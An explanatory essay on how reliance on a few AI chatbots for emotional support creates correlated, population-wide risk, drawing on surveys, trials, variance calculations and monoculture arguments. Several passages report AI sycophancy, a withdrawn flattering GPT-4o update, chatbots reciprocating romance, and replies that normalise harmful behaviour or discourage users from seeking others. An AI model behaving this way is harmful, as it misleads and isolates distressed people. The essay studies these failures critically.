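# One AI model and the emotional coping of millions: correlated influence and population-level risk

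## How people came to take their feelings to a few AI models

An AI chatbot is a program that replies in ordinary language to what a person types or says. More than a billion people now use one, mostly to look things up, write and work, and some also ask for comfort or for advice about the people in their lives. A few companies run most of the chatbots, so a great many of these private conversations pass through the same few models. A slight tendency in one model's advice can therefore reach millions of people at once.

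A woman might lie awake at one in the morning because a close friend has repeated something she said in confidence. Nobody she knows is awake, so she opens a chatbot, describes what happened and asks whether she should forgive the friend. She gets sympathy, a question or two and a suggestion to wait a few days before writing back. That same night, many other people ask the same model much the same question about a sister, a flatmate or an ex, and each gives only one side of the story.

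Such questions are a small share of what people ask, but their total number is large. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 for *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. Roughly 6% of these sought personal guidance, which it defined as asking what to do in one's own life ("Should I…?"). About 12% of the guidance conversations, or about 4,500, were about relationships.

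### Emotional coping, and what a model does to it

Emotional coping means managing distress by seeking comfort, rethinking the problem, acting on it or avoiding it. The woman in the example could do any of these without a chatbot. A model mediates her coping when she does part of it in conversation with the model, so that the model's wording has some effect on how she copes. A remark that the friend may have been careless rather than cruel helps her rethink the problem. A draft message helps her act. An hour of soothing talk may comfort her, but it may also delay the phone call that would have settled the matter. She need not be ill or in crisis for any of this to happen, and she might not describe it as "support" in a survey.

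Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, surveyed 276 members of the Belgian public who already used chatbots for this purpose. Of these, 82% had talked about personal concerns and 55% about situations in their social lives, while 14% wanted company or to feel less lonely. The most common reason for using a chatbot was that it is always available (70%). About half felt well supported by it, and 38% found it easier to talk to than a real person. Most of those seeing a therapist at the time had not told the therapist about these conversations. The researchers recruited volunteers through social media, articles and lectures, so the percentages may not hold for users in general.

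The products fall into three broad types. General assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude will take on almost any task, and emotional support is one use among hundreds. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer a character to talk to, which users often come to treat as a friend or partner. Therapy tools are built for a narrower purpose, usually with some clinical design behind them; the early versions of Woebot and Wysa mostly followed scripted decision trees. These categories overlap. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, a survey paper on American adults, lists Replika alongside Woebot as an app marketed for mental health support, and Character.ai hosts a popular "psychologist" character.

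People mostly use general assistants. In the Belgian survey, 87% of the public sample and 96% of a smaller student sample had talked to ChatGPT about their mental health. Nobody mentioned the therapy chatbots Woebot or Wysa, though Bernaerts and colleagues note that neither is available in Dutch. A good result for a therapy tool is therefore weak evidence about the assistants most people use.

### One set of weights, many conversations

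Training an AI model sets a huge collection of numbers called its weights. The company then copies the finished weights onto many machines. When the woman types her question, one machine converts her words into numbers, runs them through the weights and produces the reply a fragment at a time. Somebody else's question goes to another machine with an identical copy. Neither conversation changes the weights, although the company may later use some conversations to train a successor.

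The main difference between users is the text that the model receives along with the question. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the company, or another business that rents the model, places before the conversation, such as to be brief, speak as a cheerful tutor, or avoid certain subjects. Memory consists of notes or passages from a user's earlier chats, which the software adds to the new one. Personalisation covers the preferences that a user sets, such as a warmer or blunter tone. The same question can also get different answers by chance, because the software normally picks each fragment of text at random from among the likelier ones.

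These additions can change replies so much that a companion app and an office assistant running on the same weights may sound nothing alike. But the same weights process every prompt and stored note, so a disposition acquired in training can appear in all of these settings. One example is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. A shared tendency here means a disposition that appears on average across a model's conversations with all its users, though not necessarily in each one.

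"One model" is also a simplification because a company can run several models behind a product like ChatGPT, perhaps a smaller one for free accounts and a larger one for subscribers. In that case, hundreds of millions of people share a few sets of weights instead of one.

### How many users, and how few models

In November 2026, Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product at OpenAI, put its audience at 1.2 billion people a week, up 200 million from two months earlier (ClawBeat, 2026, *OpenAI: ChatGPT Search Is About 20% of Google's*). Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August. The two figures are not directly comparable because a monthly count includes anyone who opened the app once that month, while a weekly count is closer to a measure of habit (Lin, 2026, *Gemini Passes One Billion, Traffic Still Under Half Its Rival's*).

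Lin also cites an estimate by the analytics firm Similarweb that in October 2026 ChatGPT had 55.7% of worldwide web traffic to generative AI sites, Gemini 24.2% and Claude 11.5%, leaving less than a tenth for all other sites. Web traffic doesn't include phone apps, where Gemini benefits from being built into Android, but a separate estimate for assistant apps at the end of May gave similar shares of 46.4% for ChatGPT, 27.7% for Gemini and 10.3% for Claude.

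ChatGPT's share of the app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% about a year later, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2%, according to figures from the data firm Apptopia reported by Fortune (2026). The market has moved from one dominant company towards two or three, which is still very few for a service that so many people use.

### Who asks for emotional support

A study of 584 adult AI users in Israel, which drew wide notice in November 2026, found that nearly a third had gone to generative AI for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reported that the study appeared in the journal *Cyberpsychology, Behavior, and Social Networking*. The figure counts anyone who had done so at least once, according to Blizovsky (2026) in *In an Israeli Survey, 47% of AI Users Reporting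 Severe Distress Turned to It*.

The abstract of the preprint *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support* gives the exact share as 29.3%, rising to 47.0% among people in severe distress. Distress was the main predictor of use. People who tend to avoid depending on others were less likely to turn to AI, even when they were distressed. The survey measured each person only once, so it cannot show whether distress led people to the chatbot or the chatbot added to their distress. Either way, people who bring their feelings to a model are on average more distressed than its other users.

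American figures for the whole adult population are lower. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, of whom 49% used chatbots. Of those users, 20% said they had used them "for emotional support or advice", which is 10% of all adults. Only 4% of all adults used chatbots for companionship. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts the share using chatbots for emotional support or advice at 20% of adults under 30 and 2% of those aged 65 and over.

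Younger people also use chatbots for mental health advice. In a survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21, 19.2% had done so, equivalent to about 8.2 million young people, according to the abstract of *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026), as quoted in the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2026). Of those who had, 42.8% did so at least once a month.

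### Why the estimates differ

Bernaerts and colleagues cite a review in which published estimates ranged from 3% to 70% of AI users, and the reviewers' own approximation was 27%. Much of that variation comes from surveys counting different things.

The survey figures differ partly because they are percentages of different groups. Pew's 10% and 20% describe the same people, first as a share of all adults and then as a share of chatbot users, and only the 20% is comparable with the Israeli 29.3%. The surveys also cover different periods. In a poll by the health research organisation KFF, reported by the Boston radio station WBUR, 16% of US adults had used AI for their mental health in the past year, whereas Pew asked about use at any time.

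The wording of the question probably matters more than either. In a George Mason University survey of 507 US adults, summarised in OPEN MINDS's *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress*, 53.6% said they used AI to manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs. That wording would cover asking for a breathing exercise before an exam. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among Adolescents* (2025) defined its subject as advice or help "when feeling sad, angry, or nervous", which covers much of ordinary life but does not include companionship.

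Recruitment may also explain some of the difference between surveys. About 40% of the students who agreed to take the Belgian survey had used a chatbot for mental health support, compared with 5% in a study of American students in early 2024. Part of the gap may be real growth over two years, but the Belgian students were all in their first year of applied psychology and were answering a call for a study on this subject.

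Counts of conversations give even smaller numbers. Bernaerts and colleagues quote an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations up to July 2025, in which 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection. This is compatible with the higher survey figures, because someone who asks for recipes ninety-nine times and for comfort once would answer "yes" in a survey, though only 1% of their logged conversations would be about comfort. Even a low estimate can mean a lot of people. If one in twenty of ChatGPT's weekly users ever asks it for emotional support, that is 60 million people.

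### What people think of it

More US adults think chatbots do more to hurt than to help the people who use them for support than think the reverse, according to a Pew survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026. The results were published that August in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026). For loneliness, 39% said chatbots hurt and 19% said they help. The figures were 36% and 17% for depression, and 29% and 22% for stress. Around three in ten were not sure. Adults under 30, the group most likely to use chatbots this way, were also the most likely to say chatbots hurt lonely people (49%).

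Users judge their own experience more favorably. Of the young Americans who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, 91.7% called the advice somewhat or very helpful, and about four in five of the Belgian public sample rated their conversations as helpful. People may think that others are more easily harmed than they are. Those who got nothing out of it also probably gave up early, so a survey of current users would miss them. These ratings also don't show whether users were better off a month later.

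### Randomised trials and standard deviations

Comparing users with non-users would not settle the matter either. The Israeli figures show that distressed people are more likely to ask a chatbot for support, so users would look worse off even if the chatbot had done nothing. Following users over time would make the chatbot look more helpful than it is, because people tend to seek help when they feel at their lowest, and many would have recovered anyway.

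A randomised controlled trial deals with both problems by letting chance decide who gets the treatment. Suppose researchers toss a coin for each of 1,000 distressed students and give those who get heads access to a chatbot. The two groups will be alike on average in mood, friends, money and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. If they differ a month later by more than chance would explain, the chatbot is the likely cause.

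A trial's results also depend on what the comparison group receives. One trial divided 995 distressed Israeli students among in-person group therapy, a waiting list and Kai, a therapy tool that The Jerusalem Post said was designed with input from therapists and psychologists. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the students using Kai did better than both other groups on depression, anxiety, well-being and life satisfaction, but that symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ significantly. The waiting list shows how people fare without treatment. Group therapy is a harder comparison, and many of the students might otherwise have received it.

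Trials measure outcomes on different scales, so researchers often express the size of an effect in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how far individuals differ from the average. Suppose people score 60 on average on a well-being scale from 0 to 100, with an SD of 20. If the scores follow the usual bell shape, about two-thirds of people score between 40 and 80. An effect of 0.1 SD is then two points, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to above about 54% of it. An effect of 0.5 SD is ten points, which would move the same person above about 69%.

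These are averages, and a mean rises by two points whether everyone gains two or one person in ten gains 20 and the other nine gain nothing.

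## What correlated influence is and when it matters

Correlated influence is influence on many people that errs in the same direction because it has one source. Suppose the model the woman consulted about her friend is a little too inclined to tell people to wait before they reply. It has the same tendency in every conversation about a quarrel that night, so thousands of people put off a call they should have made. If each of them had asked a different relative, some relatives would have urged too much patience and others too much haste. Individuals would still have had bad advice, but the errors would largely have cancelled out across the group.

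Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described this worry in an interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson in September 2025. According to the transcript in The Singju Post (2025), he said he lost the most sleep over the "very small decisions" that make a model behave slightly differently while it talks to hundreds of millions of people, and less over the big moral ones. Fortune took the small decisions to include when the model refuses a question, how it frames an answer and when it pushes back. Altman also said that a team at OpenAI works on the model's behaviour and that he or the board can overrule it, so one company settles these details for all the model's users. His remarks show that at least one developer has seen the problem, but he gave no figures, so they are not evidence of the size of the effect.

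### How it differs from scale, homogenisation and contagion

Scale is the number of people an influence reaches. A hundred thousand counsellors with a hundred clients each reach ten million people, and so does one model with ten million users, but only the model is a single source. People writing about AI often confuse scale with having a single source. Forethought's *AI character is a big deal*, an essay on the dispositions companies give their models, argues that modest effects in single interactions could add up to an enormous total over hundreds of millions of interactions. This argument is about scale, and it would apply equally to the counsellors if their advice were slightly bad on average.

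Homogenisation means a fall in the variety of outputs, opinions or behaviour across a population. Correlated influence can occur without it. If a model lowers everyone's well-being by two points, the scores are as spread out as they were before. A sycophantic model might even increase variety, for example by encouraging people to leave or stay in a marriage according to what they already wanted. In other cases, people do become more alike. Altman said he had noticed real people picking up the rhythm of ChatGPT's prose and its frequent use of em dashes.

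Correlated influence occurs when one source affects many people directly, whereas contagion passes from person to person, as flu does. If wedding guests get food poisoning from the same fish, for example, keeping them apart afterwards makes no difference. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) point to the same distinction in finance in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. Distress can spread from one bank to the next, or a single shock can hit many banks at once. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) applies the distinction to groups of AI agents. Agents conform when they influence one another, whereas a monoculture results from building the group on the same or similar models. Contagion can still follow from a common source, since someone who gets advice from a model may pass it on to a sister who has never used a chatbot.

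### The formula

How much the errors cancel depends on how many advisers there are and how alike they are. Suppose there are k advisers with equal numbers of clients. Each has a tendency, which is the amount its advice moves its average client on some outcome, such as well-being. Nobody has measured these tendencies yet. The best guess for each is zero, and that guess will typically be wrong by about s, the standard deviation of the tendency. The unit of s is the standard deviation of the outcome among people, so s = 0.1 means an adviser typically moves its average client about two points up or down on the well-being scale used earlier.

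The correlation r measures how well one adviser's tendency predicts another's. At r = 0 it has no predictive value, and at r = 1 the two tendencies are identical.

The average tendency across the population is the sum of the k tendencies divided by k. The variance of a sum (variance is the SD squared) is the total of all the individual variances plus the covariances between every pair. There are k variances, each equal to s². There are k(k−1) covariances, counting each pair in both orders, and each equals rs². Dividing a sum by k divides its variance by k², so

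variance of the average = [ks² + k(k−1)rs²] / k² = s²(r + (1−r)/k).

Ross and colleagues use the same expression, in slightly different notation, for trading programs built on AI models. They call the part that shrinks as the number of advisers, k, grows "diversifiable" and the part that remains, s²r, the "floor".

The table takes s = 0.1 SD. Its last column assumes that tendencies follow the usual bell shape.

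| Who gives the advice | k | r | SD of the average tendency | Chance that the average is off by more than 0.1 SD, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | – | 0.1 | 32% |
| Four independent models | 4 | 0 | 0.05 | 5% |
| Four similar models | 4 | 0.5 | 0.079 | 21% |
| Independent counsellors | 100,000 | 0 | 0.0003 | practically nil |

Using four independent models instead of one halves the spread. If the four are moderately alike, most of that gain disappears. Adding a fifth or a tenth model of the same kind would help little, because the spread cannot fall below 0.071 with models this similar.

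Real market shares are also less equal than those in the table. For independent advisers with unequal shares, the SD of the average is s times the square root of the sum of the squared shares. Using Similarweb's estimated shares of web traffic for October 2026, and counting everything outside the top three as a fourth model, the SD is 0.062, compared with 0.05 for four equal shares. Four models this unequal reduce the SD about as much as two and a half equal ones would.

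The value of 0.1 is illustrative, but research on therapists suggests that it is not unreasonably large. In *The Relationship Between Therapist Effects and Therapy Delivery Factors*, differences between therapists accounted for 5.8% of the variation in how much patients improved. The square root of 0.058 is 0.24, so therapists' average results typically differed from the overall average by about 0.24 SD, although 43 of the 61 therapists did not differ significantly from average individually. A meta-analysis of 45 studies, cited in *Effects of the therapist's statements on the patient's outcome*, found a similar 5%. But these figures come from courses of therapy, and a chatbot that someone consults twice a month presumably has less effect.

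### The same expected harm, over a wider range

Correlation does not change the expected total harm. Suppose ten million people seek advice, and each adviser is equally likely to leave all its clients 0.1 SD better or worse off. With a hundred thousand independent counsellors, very close to five million people end up worse off. With one model, either nobody does or all ten million do, so the expected number is still five million. Each person's chance of bad advice is one in two either way, so someone who cares only about herself has no reason to mind whether other users share her adviser.

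Anyone responsible for the whole population may have good reason to worry about correlated influence if large totals do disproportionate damage. Suppose a crisis line receives 1,000 calls a night and can answer 1,100. If independent advisers send some people towards it and others away, it still gets about 1,000 calls and answers them all. If one model advises everyone and the line is equally likely to get 800 or 1,200 calls, the expected number is still 1,000, but 100 calls go unanswered in the bad case, or 50 on average. If harm grows with the square of the average shift, expected harm is proportional to the variance of that shift. Four independent models would then do a quarter of the expected harm of one model, and four with r = 0.5 would do five-eighths.

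In this example the harm rises steeply with the population's total. If each person's harm depended only on their own adviser, everyone would face the same odds under either arrangement, and the expected total harm would again be the same, even if a big shift hurt an individual far more than a small one.

Harm can also depend on what other people's advisers tell them, because advice that is harmless when one person follows it can do damage when both do. Suppose the woman and her friend each ask whether to write first, and each has an even chance of being told to wait. With independent advisers, both wait in one case out of four. If they use the same model and it gives them the same answer, both wait in one case out of two. The expected number of people who wait is one either way, but silence between the friends is twice as common when they share a model.

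Reversibility matters because tendencies change as companies replace their models. If the effects of bad advice fade within weeks, a model that makes people slightly too cautious this year may be followed by one that makes them slightly too bold, and over a decade the errors partly cancel. Lasting damage does not cancel in this way. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a study of conversations submitted by people who reported psychological harm, warns that even a small error rate can have irreversible consequences. A single death is irreversible with or without correlation, but correlation means that a great many such cases could occur before anyone traces them to a common cause.

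A model's effects are harder to trace when no unaffected group remains for comparison. If everyone in a country smoked twenty cigarettes a day, comparing neighbours would make lung cancer look like a matter of genes and bad luck, because the sick and the healthy would smoke equally. Likewise, if everyone consulted the same model, a survey would not reveal its effect. Researchers could still run a trial in which some people give up the chatbot for a month, but those people would still live among friends and relatives who used it. Chatbot use for emotional support is far from universal. In the Pew survey, only 10% of American adults had used a chatbot for this purpose.

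### Testing the definition on three cases

Suppose a hundred thousand counsellors each have a different quirk. One recommends confrontation too readily, and another sees childhood trauma everywhere. Together they may give more bad advice than any model does, but this is not correlated influence, because their errors have no common source or direction. The harm to their clients is just as real, and the practical response is to find and retrain the worst counsellors.

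Suppose tests have shown that a model makes its users 0.02 SD too ready to blame the other side in a quarrel. This influence errs in one direction and has one source, so it fits the definition. But its size is known, so the formula has no range of possible totals to describe. The harm is 0.02 SD times the number of users, and counsellors who all had the same bias would do the same harm, so the concern here is scale. A company can weigh the harm against the model's benefits, correct the bias, or warn people about it.

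Correlation becomes a risk of its own when nobody has tested for the bias, which could be anywhere from zero to 0.1 SD or more in either direction. All the conditions above then apply. Users will also struggle to notice the problem, because two friends who compare advice from the same model will find that it matches, and may take this as a sign that the advice is sound.

### Human counsellors share training and culture too

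Real counsellors are less independent than those in the table, because they read the same textbooks, follow the same fashions and mostly grew up in the same few cultures. Even a small correlation makes 0.0003 far too low. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between the errors of human forecasters. If counsellors' tendencies had r = 0.2, the spread for a hundred thousand of them would be 0.045, nearly as large as for four independent models. A hundred thousand counsellors would then reduce the spread barely more than a thousand would.

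The objection is right about the counsellors, but it assumes that the models are independent. In Spiro's own test, the forecasting errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77. Four models with that correlation would have a spread of 0.091, about twice that of the human profession. Forecasting is very different from comforting people, and errors across many questions are only a rough guide to how similar two advisers' tendencies are. Still, the human advantage seems to be one of degree, and it comes from people being less alike than models are. The number of counsellors contributes much less than the table suggests.

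Training can further narrow the differences between therapists. *Differential between-therapist effects in more versus less standardized therapies for depression* found that therapists accounted for 16% of the variation in clinician-rated depression among patients in a psychodynamic therapy, but only 2% in cognitive behavioural therapy, which is more standardised. The gap was smaller on patients' own ratings, at 16% against 6%. Therapists who follow a common method get more similar results, whether the method is good or bad. Such studies compare therapists with one another, so they cannot detect an error that the whole profession shares. If cognitive behavioural therapy had a subtle fault, its therapists would pass it on much as an AI model does, though each of them would also have supervisors, colleagues and patients who might notice.

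### A model's answers depend on the user

Another objection is that a model doesn't give everyone the same advice. Its replies depend on what each person says, and even the same question can get different answers.

Some of this variation is chance, which averages out over many conversations. The effect of one conversation can be split into the model's shared tendency and a part specific to that conversation. Suppose the shared tendency is 0.1 and the specific part has an SD of 1. No individual user could detect the tendency. Over a million conversations, though, the average of the specific parts has an SD of only about 0.001, while the shared tendency stays at 0.1. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a similar pattern among forecasting agents. Agents running on the same model did not make identical mistakes, but their errors had a correlation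 of about 0.68, so ten of them were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters.

The rest of the variation comes from the user, but the model may respond to every user by the same rule. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 391,000 messages from people who had had bad experiences with chatbots. The chatbots were 7.4 times more likely to express romantic interest after the user had done so. Someone who never flirted would rarely see this behaviour, but the chatbots were disposed to reciprocate with anyone who did. Because the sample was limited to people with bad experiences, it can't show how often this happens to ordinary users.

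Sycophancy is the most important rule of this kind, and whether its influence is correlated depends on which outcome is measured. If a couple quarrel and each partner describes the quarrel to the same model, which sides with whoever is typing, its effects on their opinions about who was right average to zero. But both partners come away more confident that they were right and less inclined to apologise. Researchers who recorded only people's opinions would conclude that the model had no overall influence.

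A shared rule can also affect some people more than others. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) surveyed people with suicidal thoughts or other mental health concerns about their use of chatbots for emotional support. Of these, 54% reported that the AI had made a harmful behaviour seem normal, discouraged them from talking to others or reinforced an unfounded belief, all of which the researchers regarded as facilitating harm. Such reports were more common among people who had been psychiatric inpatients (r = 0.33), had active suicidal thoughts (r = 0.31) or were younger, but were not significantly related to how often people used AI. Distressed people may say things that bring out a model's worst habits, or they may notice or remember bad replies more. If the first explanation is right, a small average shift could hide a larger one among the people least able to cope with it.

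### Good tendencies and repairs also reach everyone

The same survey found that even more participants had experienced good behaviours. Depending on the behaviour, 85–98% had received warmth, coping plans, help organising their thoughts, new ways of seeing a problem or referrals to other help, and 72–87% of those who had experienced each behaviour endorsed it outright. No profession could give so many people a calm reply in the middle of the night. The figures are self-reported and do not establish that these replies improved anyone's health.

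In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues showed how the same correlation can help or harm. As AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price of an asset stayed closer to its true value, because the AI traders all read the evidence correctly and acted on it together. The researchers then told every AI trader, in the same false commentary, that the signal of the asset's value was 25–30% too high. With only AI traders in the market, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times that of a market of random traders. They leave open whether anything similar happens outside finance, and a quarrel between friends has no equivalent of a true price against which to measure errors.

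A single source is also easier to test and repair. Examining a hundred thousand counsellors for a subtle bias would take years, and retraining them would take longer. A company can run one model through thousands of test conversations before release and fix later faults for all users at once, as OpenAI did when it withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025. If the company looks for the right fault, the correlated case has an advantage that the formula leaves out. In the formula, s is the uncertainty that remains after testing, and thorough testing makes it smaller.

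Repairing the model cannot undo what people have already done on its advice. The repair is also a common shock, a single change that reaches all users at about the same time. The new version may have an unknown tendency of its own, and some users will have valued the behaviour that the company removes. *Affective AI Safety* notes that people attached to a companion app can feel grief when the platform changes.

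## The monoculture argument and how well it fits emotional support

Monoculture means that many people or institutions rely on the same system, or on systems that share components. The word comes from farming, and most of the research on algorithmic monoculture concerns hiring and lending, where many firms buy the same screening software. The argument against it needs four premises:

- Many people rely on one system.
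- The system has flaws.
- The flaws strike the same kinds of people every time, or push everyone in the same direction.
- Nothing outside the system corrects them.

If all four hold, a flaw that would matter little in one adviser among thousands can become a problem for society. But emotional support differs from hiring and lending in ways that weaken some versions of the argument and strengthen others.

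### Corn and computers

In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15% of the American corn crop, a loss that Bruns (2017) put at $1.0 billion in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*. Most of the hybrid seed that farmers planted that year came from plants with the same trait, Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, which stops a plant from making pollen and so makes hybrid seed cheaper to produce. Bauer notes in *The Corn Blight Problem* that the disease had been minor in the United States until a new race of the fungus adapted to corn with the Texas trait.

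The best-known software case dates from July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update, which SecurityWeek (2024) described as a routine configuration change. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the disruption was wide because many companies that run critical services used CrowdStrike.

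Both disasters needed a shared weakness and a common trigger. The corn shared the Texas trait, and the trigger was the new race of fungus. The computers depended on the same security program, and the trigger was the update. In emotional support, the shared weakness might be sycophancy, and the trigger might be a model update or a wave of layoffs that sends many distressed people to the same chatbot in the same month.

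The analogy is weaker because damage from bad emotional support is harder to notice. Farmers could see blighted fields, and the corn epidemic lasted only one year, as *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024) points out. Someone who gets slightly bad advice about a quarrel notices nothing unusual. A slight bias in the model also operates every day, without needing a trigger.

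### A better algorithm that leaves both firms worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses a model of hiring to show that monoculture can do harm even without a shock. In the model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter. The firms hire in random order, and the second takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. The recruiters make independent mistakes, but if both firms use the algorithm, they get the same ranking.

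An example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. Two of three candidates are equally good and one is bad. A recruiter ranks the bad candidate first 40% of the time and last 60% of the time. The algorithm never ranks the bad candidate first, but ranks them second 70% of the time. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the bad candidate.

| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
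|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiter | 32% | 40% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 10.5% | 35% |

Each firm lowers its own risk of hiring the bad candidate by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore use it, and each faces a 35% risk, compared with 32% if both had kept their recruiters. The firm that hires first now never gets the bad candidate, but the second firm takes the next name on the same list, which is the bad candidate 70% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road can make every driver's journey longer.

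The losses in their own examples are small. With three firms and four candidates whose quality ranges from 0 to 1, each firm's average result was about 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 with recruiters. In another example, the total quality of the people hired was about 4% lower. They also found that sharing an algorithm makes no difference under one standard model of rankings. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) put a limit on the possible loss in a similar hiring market and concluded that monoculture there seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare.

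This result gives little reason to worry about many people getting comfort from one model, because it depends on firms competing for the same candidates. The second firm does worse because the first has already hired a good one. When the woman from the first section asks a chatbot about her friend, she doesn't leave anyone else with a worse reply. If a model gives each person better advice than they would otherwise have had, the whole population will usually be better off. The exceptions are cases where one person's action changes what is best for another, as when two friends each wait for the other to write first.

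### People who fail everywhere

Another version of the argument is about the people affected by the decisions. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) imagine a hiring manager who interviews only candidates with purple shoelaces. The rule is arbitrary, meaning that it does not serve the manager's aims. Creel and Hellman argue that it wrongs nobody, because applicants have no general right to a sensible decision, although special circumstances such as a promise can create such a right.

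A rejected job applicant can normally try another manager, who will have different quirks. If one algorithm replaces a thousand managers, the same quirk may keep that person out of a whole line of work. Creel and Hellman argue that this exclusion from important opportunities is the moral problem, whether or not the rule behind it is arbitrary. An arbitrary rule makes the exclusion worse because the rule has no justification. They add that an algorithm can pass the usual tests of fairness between groups and still misjudge the same individuals every time. They propose making decisions less uniform, for instance by building some randomness into the algorithm.

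Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, gave this idea a measure. They define outcome homogenisation as the extent to which particular individuals or groups get bad outcomes from every decision-maker they deal with. This is narrower than the general loss of variety that "homogenisation" usually means. Their measure is a ratio:

outcome homogenisation = share of people whom every system fails / the product of the systems' failure rates.

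The denominator is the share expected if the failures were independent. Suppose two lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of applicants. If their errors were independent, 1% of applicants would be wrongly refused by both. If the real figure is 4%, the ratio is 4, and if both lenders wrongly refuse exactly the same people, it is 10.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested their "component-sharing hypothesis" that systems built from the same parts will fail the same people more often. They first trained sets of models on data about people's credit, jobs and insurance. In some sets, all the models learned from the same individuals, and in others, each model learned from different individuals in the same dataset. Error rates were nearly identical, but models trained on the same individuals generally had more failures in common. In the census data, the ratio was consistently higher for individuals than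 for racial groups, where it stayed close to 1.

Sharing a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks, gave mixed results. The researchers built systems to tell from photographs whether celebrities were wearing earrings or a necklace. Contrary to the hypothesis, systems trained from scratch failed the same people more often than systems built on a shared foundation model. The researchers suspect that the foundation model's much broader training data kept the systems from picking up oddities in the celebrity photographs. Failures overlapped more when developers trained only a small component on top of the foundation model than when they retrained all its weights.

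A companion app and a therapy tool built on the same model may therefore fail different people if their makers have retrained it heavily. Many products change only the system prompt and leave the weights unchanged, so their failures probably overlap more. Both inferences come from image and text classification, where a failure is a wrong label. Nobody has run the equivalent test on emotional support, and researchers would first have to agree on what counts as failing someone in distress.

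### Comfort is not scarce

Manish Raghavan, who co-wrote the 2021 hiring model, has since defended monoculture against many of its critics. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety, though a shared algorithm may change who those ten are. They also find no general reason to expect a shared algorithm to shut out a whole social group more often than varied algorithms would. Variety is safer if every available algorithm is known to be extremely biased against some group, but a single algorithm is safer if it is known that none is, because with varied algorithms an unlucky combination of less biased rankings can still shut a group out.

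The defence relies on the number of jobs being fixed, and Hedden and Raghavan give a case where the defence fails. Film juries can all name the same best actor, so if they all used one ranking, more actors would probably go without a prize. Likewise, no quota fixes how many people can get good emotional support, so the number who get none can rise or fall.

Suppose each of three chatbots serves one user in ten badly. If their failures are independent, only one person in a thousand will be served badly by all three. If they run on the same model and fail the same people, one in ten will be. Comfort is not scarce in the way jobs are, which makes Kleinberg and Raghavan's result irrelevant here but makes Creel and Hellman's argument stronger than it is in hiring.

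The calculation assumes that people who get bad support look for better support elsewhere. Job applicants know when they have been turned down, but someone whom a chatbot has flattered or soothed into doing nothing may leave the conversation content, and will then gain little from the availability of other chatbots. For such people, the only effect of variety would be that they did not all get the same kind of bad advice.

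The nearest equivalent to the applicant rejected everywhere is a type of person whom the model serves badly every time and who has no other source of support. Former psychiatric inpatients, who reported more harmful replies in the survey described in the previous section, may be one example. Other types may be harder to label, such as people who describe despair as a joke or ask practical questions when they are desperate. A company that compared average results by age or sex could miss them, much as the comparison of racial groups missed most of the overlap in the census data.

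The ratio that Bommasani and colleagues devised doesn't help assess the risk to people who have no confidant other than the model. With a single source of support, the observed and expected failure rates are the same, so the ratio is always 1 however bad the source is. The risk to these people depends on how often the model fails them and how serious the failures are. If it fails one in twenty of them, those people get no good support at all. If each also had a friend, and the friends failed one in five independently of the model, the share with no good support would fall to one in a hundred.

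### How far the other premises hold

Hundreds of millions of people use the same few models, but they rely on them for comfort far less than American farmers relied on the Texas trait in 1970. Most American adults have never asked a chatbot for emotional support, and many of those who have can also turn to friends, relatives or a therapist. Still, the CrowdStrike outage shows that a failure affecting a small share of systems can cause widespread harm if it hits the places where failure does the most damage. People who seek emotional support from chatbots are, on average, more distressed than other users.

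Few people dispute that the models have flaws, and every friend and counsellor has flaws too. We can conclude little from this premise until someone has measured how large the models' flaws are.

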